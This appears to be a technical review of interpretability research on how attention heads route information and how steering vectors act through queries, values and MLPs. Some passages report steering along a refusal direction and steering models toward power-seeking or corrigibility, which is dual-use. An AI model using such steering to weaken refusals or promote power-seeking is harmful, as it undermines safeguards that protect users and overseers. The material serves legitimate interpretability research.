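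To freeze attention, they ran the model twice for each new token. The first run had no added direction, and they saved its attention patterns at every layer. The second run had the direction but used the saved patterns. They froze the values in the same way. They also removed two direct effects of the direction by subtracting it from the input to every head's values or from the input to the MLPs. The table gives the loss in steering performance, in percentage points, over two sets of 100 prompts in each model.

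| What they removed | Average loss | Range over models and prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| all changes in attention patterns | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| all changes in values | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| the steering value vectors | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| the direction's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

The paper reports these losses as percentages, but they are differences between success rates. Dividing each loss by steering's original effect gives averages of roughly 10%, 72%, 53% and 51%. The ranking stays the same, and attention still matters far less than the values.

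This is strong evidence that the refusal direction can work without moving attention. The freeze removes the interaction as well as the routing, as restoring the old attention did in the four-run example, and the loss is still small. The freeze also covers every head at once, so later heads can't compensate by attending elsewhere, as they seemed to do in the Aunt Sally experiment.

The loss from freezing the values is harder to interpret. A value in a late layer can change because the direction is present in the residual stream, because an earlier MLP responded to it, or because an earlier head attended to a different token. Freezing the values removes all of these changes. Removing only the steering value vectors caused a loss about 73% as large, so most of the values' contribution seems to come from the direction itself passing through the OV circuits.

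None of the four tests lets the added direction act through attention alone, so we don't know how much effect the steered attention patterns would have in an otherwise unsteered run. They could have a sizeable effect on their own but add little when the values are steered too. Cheng and colleagues tested one behaviour and one layer per model, and point out that other concepts could work differently.

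### When only the queries change

Adding a vector to a head's queries does not change its keys or values. In the four-run test, the head's old and new values would be identical, so the whole change in its output would come from routing. Later heads then receive different inputs, so their queries, keys and values may all change, but the effect has to start with the original head's attention.

Luo and colleagues studied how this kind of steering affects a model's other abilities. For each head, they defined the focus tokens as the smallest set that received 80% of the attention without steering. Query steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest of the text, and did so more often at higher strengths. In one example, they steered the model towards power-seeking while it solved a maths problem. Its output described the cost of a pizza as missing, although the prompt included it.

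One could try to prevent this by removing the parts of the steering vector that distinguish one key from another. Removing all of them would stop the steering completely, but Luo and colleagues found that removing just the directions that account for 20% of the variance in the keys largely ended the steering's effect on a test of truthfulness. The model's performance on other tasks recovered. This steering apparently depends on the directions along which keys vary most.

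Their solution is to block only the harmful shifts. For a focus token $a$ and another token $b$, adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the gap between their scores by $\lambda\, r^T(k_a - k_b)/\sqrt{d_k}$. The average squared change over many such pairs is

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{d_k}\, r^T\, \Sigma\, r, \qquad \Sigma = E\big[(k_a - k_b)(k_a - k_b)^T\big]$$

A few directions account for most of $\Sigma$. Luo and colleagues remove enough of these directions from the steering vector to cover 90% of the total, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb the gaps most. These heads can still redistribute attention among the focus tokens, or among the other tokens.

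This selective projection reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept over 95% of the steering effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on grade-school maths was 75.2% without steering, 22.5% with ordinary query steering and 66.6% with the projection. The projection kept at least 94% of the gain in steering score over the unsteered model on each of the four behaviours tested.

The result supports the view that the wanted behaviour and most of the damage come from different shifts of attention. Luo and colleagues suspect that the wanted behaviour comes mainly from redistributing attention among the focus tokens, but they haven't ruled out shifts among the other tokens or small remaining shifts between the two groups.

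The problem gets worse in longer texts. In one test, the same model was steered to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact hidden in a long text. As the text grew from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, compliance with the format under ordinary query steering fell from 88.5% to 36.4%, and retrieval accuracy fell from 99.5% to 72.6%. At the longer length, the projected version reached 71.6% compliance and 88.2% retrieval accuracy, compared with 97.8% retrieval accuracy for the unsteered model. This is only one model and one formatting task, but we would expect a decline if the steering has to compete with more tokens in the softmax.

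### Why the two results don't conflict

Moving attention is mostly unnecessary for the kind of steering in the refusal experiment, but it is enough for the kind in the query experiment. These results are compatible because the experiments add the direction at different places and test different behaviours.

A direction added to the residual stream can still act through the values and the MLPs when attention is frozen, whereas one added to the queries can affect a head's output only by changing its attention. When every token gains the same direction, every head can pass on its steering value vector whichever tokens it attends to. If only a few tokens gained the direction, what a head carried would depend on whether it attended to them, and the changes in their keys could also move attention. The loss from freezing attention may not be small in that case.

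Torop and colleagues compared adding vectors to the queries, the values and the input of the attention layer. With mean-difference vectors, which point from the average of one set of examples to the average of another, adding to the attention input has the same effect as adding to the queries and values separately at equal strength. But additions to the queries could be 3 to 8 times larger before the model's text became ungrammatical or incoherent, while the limit for the attention input was close to the limit for the values.

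This could explain why refusal steering makes so little use of attention. If a direction reaches both the queries and the values, its effect on the values limits how strong the experimenter can make it, and at that strength the queries may barely change where heads attend. This explanation still needs a test, because Torop and colleagues didn't study refusal, and Cheng and colleagues added their direction to the residual stream instead of the attention input. One test would be to freeze attention again while gradually strengthening only the query part of the refusal direction.

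Torop and colleagues call their method DISCO because it disentangles the query and value parts of steering. Varying the two strengths separately gave the best result in many of their experiments, but which part worked better alone depended on the task. The table shows some of their results for promoting a behaviour. The last three rows use scores from 1 to 4 assigned by a language model.

| Behaviour and model | Unsteered | Queries | Values | Both |
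|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthfulness, multiple choice (Llama 3.1 8B) | 72.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| truthfulness, free answers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 46.1% | 65.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| power-seeking (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.83 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| power-seeking (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.62 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| corrigibility (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.94 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 |

Torop and colleagues suggest that steering queries works well on multiple choice because the model benefits from attending to the correct answer, which is already in the prompt. When the model answers freely, there is no such token. This explanation is plausible, although the two methods were almost equal on multiple choice in Gemma 2 9B. The power-seeking results also differ between models, so we can't tell which route works from behaviour alone.

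In these rows, changing queries alone adds 1.35 to the corrigibility score, changing values alone adds 0.99, and changing both adds 1.55. The combined gain is 0.79 less than the sum of the separate gains (an interaction of −0.79), but this doesn't establish that the two routes largely duplicate each other. The experimenters chose the strengths for the combined method separately, and the maximum score of 4 leaves less room for a second improvement. A proper test would use the same strengths and heads across four runs that change neither, queries alone, values alone, and both.

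### Reasoning vectors in the last layers

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced the effects of vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the added vector, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They then studied a vector added just before the last layer, where it can affect attention only in that layer.

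In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding the vector after that attention layer, just before the MLP, kept more than half of the improvement. Adding it to the values of one head recovered the rest, while adding it to the queries or keys of any single head had little effect. That head seems to multiply the vector by a fixed matrix here and pass on the result, whatever the attention pattern is. If so, a suitable vector added after attention could replace the head's contribution. Sinii and colleagues trained such a vector, and it worked about as well.

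In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping attention kept about 70% of the improvement, but no single head accounted for the rest. Several heads may contribute together, and testing them one at a time can't show whether they do so by moving attention or by passing the vector through their values. A vector trained to be added after attention again matched the original, so the improvement doesn't require the attention route in this model either.

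A vector added this late can affect attention only in the few layers that remain, so these results may not hold for earlier layers. Vectors added in the middle of the model often worked well too, but Sinii and colleagues found their effects harder to trace to a single component.

They also trained a vector that is added after the last layer, where it can't affect attention at the current token. In the Qwen model, it mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Just starting the answer with "To" gave about three quarters of the same improvement. Every later token can attend to that "To", so a direction can also redirect attention indirectly by changing the text. The freezing experiment on refusal doesn't rule out this indirect effect, because the unsteered run that supplies the attention patterns processes the text the steered model has already written.

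### Changing the values of chosen tokens

As a model writes, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) edit the cached values to make a model follow its system prompt (the operator's instructions) when a user's message conflicts with it. They strengthen the values of the system instruction and weaken those of the user's conflicting message.

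Multiplying the value of token $j$ by $m_j$ gives the output $\sum_j A_{ij}\, m_j\, v_j$, which is what the head would produce if its attention weights were $m_j A_{ij}$. Attention steering uses the same multipliers but then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{m_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l m_l A_{il}}$$

This is equivalent to adding $\log m_j$ to each score. In the original three-token example, multiplying token 2's value by 3.5, the paper's default, raises the feature's input from 0.32 to 1.12, which is enough to activate it. Multiplying its attention weight by 3.5 and rescaling raises the input only to 0.88. Attention steering also reduces the other two tokens' contributions, while the value edit leaves them unchanged. Moving attention cannot raise the input above 3, but the value edit can raise it without limit.

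Zeng and colleagues edit cached values only in heads where the conflicting instruction contributes more than the system instruction to the model's first predicted token. On one set of conflicts, this raised the share of answers in which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Across four such sets, attention steering reached 58% to 79%, less than value steering on each set. Attention steering also took 2.4 times as long per token because it has to build the full attention matrix, which fast attention software avoids. Value steering slowed the model by about 1%.

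Value steering has side effects too. Editing all the heads made the model produce repetitive text in 0.29% of cases, compared with 0.02% when editing only the selected heads. A simpler version, which strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user message by a smaller amount reduced this loss to about two points, but the model then followed the system instruction less often.

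An edit can fix a problem without changing the mechanism that caused it. In a typical failure that Zeng and colleagues examined, the model attended mostly to the user's conflicting instruction, so the problem was at least partly one of routing, but they fixed it by changing the values. We therefore can't conclude from a successful edit, whether to values or to attention, that the model would normally have solved the problem the same way.

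### Using attention without moving it

Information can depend on attention to reach its destination even if the attention pattern never changes. For example, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the vector at this bit's token to encode the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged.

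The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state to compute from and not just a particular answer.

Under the first set of rules, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The connection runs from the token with the edited state to the position where the model predicts the next state. This shows that the edited information travels through attention, but not that the edit made the model attend there. Freezing the connection at its original strength would test that, since the information could still get through. Under the other rules, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

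Shih and colleagues also asked whether successful steering recreates what a model does naturally. They used function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One was for changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model, and the other for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They added each vector to prompts in which the example answers had been shuffled. They compared the effect with that of taking the model's own vectors from correct prompts and inserting them repeatedly from the chosen layer onwards.

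The function vectors produced 54% of that reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt. Scaled down to the natural length, they had almost no effect (less than 2%). Inserting the model's own vector at that one layer also did almost nothing. In Qwen, several other directions of the same length as the unscaled function vector worked at least as well, though a random one did much worse.

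Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, and they did not measure how much of these effects came through attention and how much through values. A split measured with additions this large might not apply well to ordinary features, because neither normalization nor softmax responds in proportion to the size of an addition. A four-run test could therefore give different shares for attention and values at natural strength than on a steered model.

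## Is a single attention head the right unit for explaining routing?

Researchers usually name a head after what it does on one kind of prompt, as with name movers and concordance heads, but the head may do something else on other text. Luger and colleagues checked this for two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had named. One helps measure line width, and the other selects the answer to a multiple-choice question.

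### A head with three jobs

The line-width head is in an early layer. On ordinary text it attends from one line break to the previous one, as expected, but it also attends between the parts of words that the tokenizer has split, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The tokenizer also splits the years 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1".

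These three behaviours cover most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. To see whether the head processes them differently, they plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which these vary most. In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters. A stronger test, which Luger and colleagues leave for later, would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

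The years also show a limit of QK attribution. On individual examples, the attributions paired a key-side feature for "1" with a query-side feature for the other three digits, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff. An attribution for 1776 lists what raised the score for that year, but it doesn't show at which year the match would fail.

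Many heads may mix several operations. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by operation, leaving out attention to sinks. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. But this result depends on the list of operations, because a head with one general job would look like a mixture if the list divided that job into several.

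### One job or many?

The answer-selecting head may be a case of this. None of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs form a continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore ran QK attributions on other kinds of text, including a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature was active because the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copied the content at the marked token.

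The features differed from text to text. For example, the query-side feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key-side feature for sentiment. But the head's key weights turn the "correct answer" feature and other features for relevant content into similar keys, even though these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. This suggests that the head has one job across these texts, although the differences in features could mean that it has many jobs that only look alike.

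For example, the feature vectors (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, but if a head's key weights keep just the first number, both vectors produce the same key. Only what the two features have in common can then affect attention.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head's only job is to identify what the model is about to mention so that the model can repeat it. They aren't fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on every text. If they are right, a list of feature pairs makes this head look more complicated than it is. By contrast, a description of the line-width head based on one task was too simple, because it left out two of the head's jobs.

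### Why splitting up heads is difficult

A head is polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs. In attention superposition, one job is spread across several heads and may be hard to recognize in any one of them. A job can also be high-rank, meaning that it needs many dimensions at once. Dividing or combining heads would not simplify such a job. The answer-selecting head may do a job of this kind.

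Unlike an MLP neuron, an attention head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream. If it responds to both Korean text and academic citations, it writes the same direction for both, and later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, up to 64 of them orthogonal in GPT-2 small. If it uses one for years and another for line breaks, later layers can distinguish the two from its output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head is polysemantic without superposition.

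All of a head's jobs still share one softmax. This hardly matters for the line-width head, because its jobs start from different tokens. But a head could attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. For example, with scores of 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the sink, B gets 95% of the attention when A is absent and 5% when A is present.

If we replaced this head with one unit for A and another for B, each with its own softmax, the unit for B would still have to include A as a distractor that carries no information. Otherwise it would attend to B in both cases. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads use priorities like this, because they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time.

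### Do real models spread a job over several heads?

Researchers have built a toy model that stores five attention jobs in two heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that heads in real language models do something similar, but they knew of no confirmed example. The boundary heads that detect the end of a line don't qualify, because each can be understood on its own.

There is indirect evidence against treating a single head as the unit. *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, compared trained features that could move information through a combination of heads with features restricted to one head each. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

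He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a large set of small attention units to replace the heads of Pythia-160M, and then traced each unit back to the original heads. About half of the units came mainly from a single head, a quarter came from two, and the rest came from three or more. (Elsewhere the paper says that only about 25% of units span several heads.)

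A unit that draws on several heads isn't necessarily a case of superposition in the sense Luger and colleagues are looking for. For example, one unit performs induction on the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads. Both are known induction heads, so the unit may only combine two copies of a behavior that is visible in each. The comparison by Jermyn and colleagues has a similar weakness, because features restricted to one head would also do worse if heads simply shared the work.

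*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks an attention layer's weights into components that can span multiple heads, and most do. It studies three behaviours in one layer, including attention to the previous token and the movement of information from the previous syntactic boundary. These results are further evidence that heads share work, but confirming a case would also require showing that the behaviour is hard to recognize in each head alone.

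The same approach can find parts smaller than a head. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines why an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 attends to the second "John" in the indirect object task. Much of this attention came from a query component that responds to prepositions and a key component that responds more strongly to the second mention of a name. Removing them changed the attention pattern significantly. The pair of components seems to be a better unit than the whole head for explaining this one step.

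### How many dimensions does one job need?

The simplest unit would have a QK circuit of rank one, which compares a single query-side direction with a single key-side direction. The score is then a product of two numbers:

$$s_{ij} = a_i\, b_j$$

A rank-one unit gives each pair of tokens the score $a_i b_j$, where $a_i$ depends only on the querying token and $b_j$ only on the other token. If $a_i$ is positive, the token with the largest $b_j$ gets the highest score, and if $a_i$ is negative, the token with the smallest does. With three names in a text, the name with the middle $b_j$ never gets the highest score, so a rank-one unit can't perform induction on names in general.

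More dimensions make it easier to separate the right token from the rest. Two would be enough in principle, because 100 names could be spaced evenly around a circle and each query would match its own name best. But the neighbouring name would score $\cos 3.6°$ times as much, or 99.8%, so a gap of 3 between the two would require scores of about 1,500. If each name had its own direction at right angles to the others, a score of 3 would be enough.

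Experiments also suggest that routing needs many dimensions. Jermyn et al. could not accurately rebuild attention patterns from rank-one matches with a reasonable number active at once. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the researchers added. Some of these were more specific than ordinary induction, such as features for surnames or for syllables beginning with C or K. Similarly, He et al. found that their units became much less accurate when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads.

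These results can be consistent with the earlier finding by Franco and colleagues that one to four pairs of singular vectors usually explain a head's attention, because that count is for a single prompt. An induction head might need one direction for "Mary" in one text and another for "Potter" in the next, and many directions over all texts. Luger and colleagues think most jobs might fit into two to six dimensions, though some may need almost as many as the head has.

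The number of dimensions in the OV circuit varies too. Jermyn and colleagues had expected some jobs to involve moving one piece of information and others, such as copying, to involve moving many. To roughly measure how much information moves together, they grouped features that use the same heads in the same proportions. The group sizes formed a continuum, with no sign of two distinct kinds.

### Replacing heads with simpler units

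Three existing tools split an attention layer's output into many features, each of which writes in a single direction. They differ mainly in where the attention pattern comes from.

An attention-output SAE is trained on an attention layer's output, which is computed after the heads have attended. Jermyn and colleagues added features from such SAEs to attribution graphs, which then showed the layer and token where attention had brought in information. This helped less than they had hoped, since many of the features were easy to guess from the original graph. The features can't explain why the heads attended where they did, and one feature may come from different heads on different prompts.

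A multi-token transcoder gives each feature $k$ a fixed combination of heads. It computes the feature's activation $f_k(x_j)$ at every earlier token and moves it to token $i$ using a mixture of the original attention patterns:

$$z_{ik} = \sum_j \Big( \sum_h \ell_{kh}\, A^{(h)}_{ij} \Big)\, f_k(x_j)$$

It then writes $z_{ik}$ times the feature's output direction at token $i$. The loadings $\ell_{kh}$ are learned and stay the same for every text, unlike the head loadings that Kamath and colleagues calculate for each edge. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 of these features on an 18-layer model. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Others had negative loadings and subtracted the previous token from the current one, possibly to detect a change.

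The transcoder shows where a feature's information starts and where it arrives, but it doesn't explain the attention patterns. If the original head attended to "Sally", so does the transcoder, and the reason is still in the original QK circuit.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the method He and colleagues used, learns new attention patterns. Each Lorsa unit $h$ reads one direction $w_v$ from earlier tokens and writes one direction $w_o$:

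$$z_{ih} = \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\big(w_v^{(h)} \cdot x_j\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\ \in\ \text{top}\ K} z_{ih}\, w_o^{(h)}$$

Only the $K$ units with the largest $z_{ih}$ are active at a token. Groups of 64 or 128 units share a QK circuit because full-size queries and keys for every unit would take too many resources.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
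| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Lorsa recovers more specific versions of many known kinds of head, including units for induction on last names and units that attend to the sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, six units bring the numbers in "36+62=" to the final token. Three of them identify the first number. One responds to values from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 satisfies all three. The other three units identify 62 in a similar way.

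He and colleagues also asked a language model to describe units from examples and then predict their behaviour on other texts. Lorsa scored higher than attention-output SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. In the 2026 version of the paper, they also report units that perform induction on characters instead of whole tokens.

The main concern with using Lorsa to explain routing is that it learns to reproduce a layer's output and not its attention patterns, so a unit might produce the right output by attending somewhere the original heads did not. When He and colleagues kept the original QK circuits fixed, Lorsa failed to explain 12.4% of the variance in the output, compared with 11.2% or 11.3% when it could learn its own. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK circuits lack. This improves accuracy slightly but makes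 it less certain that a unit's attention has the same causes as attention in the original model. Comparing a unit's pattern with those of the heads it came from, or editing the matching features in the original model, would help to test this.

Units that share a QK circuit also can't be fully understood separately. Most Lorsa units are never active, which wastes much of the computation. Later research, listed in the OpenMOSS team's software library *Llamascopium*, traces inactive features to the small number of dimensions that attention outputs mostly occupy. OpenMOSS also developed Lorsa.

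Luger and colleagues point out that all three tools also split up jobs that need many output directions. For example, the tools represent a head that copies any word as a long list of features for copying particular words. Each feature is easier to read, but the list hides that the head treats all the words the same way.

### Graphs with attention units

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models. Each attention unit is its own node in the resulting attribution graphs.

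Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, it lists the individual features that contribute most on the query and key sides, and the feature pairs that contribute most together. On a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, a researcher could see which features made a unit that copies "Sally" attend there, without first calculating head loadings.

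This convenience depends on how well Lorsa replaces the original attention layers. Kamath and colleagues chose not to replace attention layers because of accumulated errors. The lists of contributors also describe Lorsa's QK circuits, so the same doubt applies to the whole graph, which may explain Lorsa's attention rather than the original model's.

### Training the model to attend to fewer tokens

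One can also change the model so that it is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate $G_{ij}$ to each connection between two tokens. The gate is 1 or 0, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key:

$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad r_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's prediction error stays below a set limit.

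GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, fewer than ten per head on a 64-token text, and its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

The explanations also became smaller. In ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the behaviour, compared with 61 in the original model. Calculating one graph took minutes instead of hours.

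In the earlier example with the opposite of "large", the original GPT-2 needed more than forty heads, compared with five in the sparse model. The "opposite" features acted mainly on the keys, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku they acted on the queries. Different models may therefore use the same features to direct attention in different ways.

The gates act after softmax, which changes two rules of ordinary attention. The remaining weights can add up to less than one, so a head can write almost nothing without needing a sink. A closed connection can also still lower the weights of open ones, an effect that counting only the open connections would miss. In the three-token example with scores of (5, 3, 0), token 2 gets a weight of 0.12. Closing the gate on token 1 stops the head from carrying anything from it, but token 2's weight stays at 0.12 because token 1's score still counts in the softmax.

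The main drawback is that the sparse model is no longer the original one. Draye and colleagues show that it performs about as well on several benchmarks, but it could reach the same answers by a different route. A simple circuit in the sparse GPT-2 is therefore a hypothesis about the ordinary GPT-2. They also trained on short texts (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo) and leave open how well the method works for tasks that need dense or long-range attention. Even when a prompt involves fewer heads, each of those heads may have more than one function on other text.

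*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained from the start with most of their weights at zero. At the same prediction loss, their circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. Training a sparse model avoids reinterpreting an existing one, but it can't explain the routing in models people already use. Tools for examining one sparse model, trained on Python code, are now public. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) caution in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that this release is not yet fully validated and covers only the model's MLPs.
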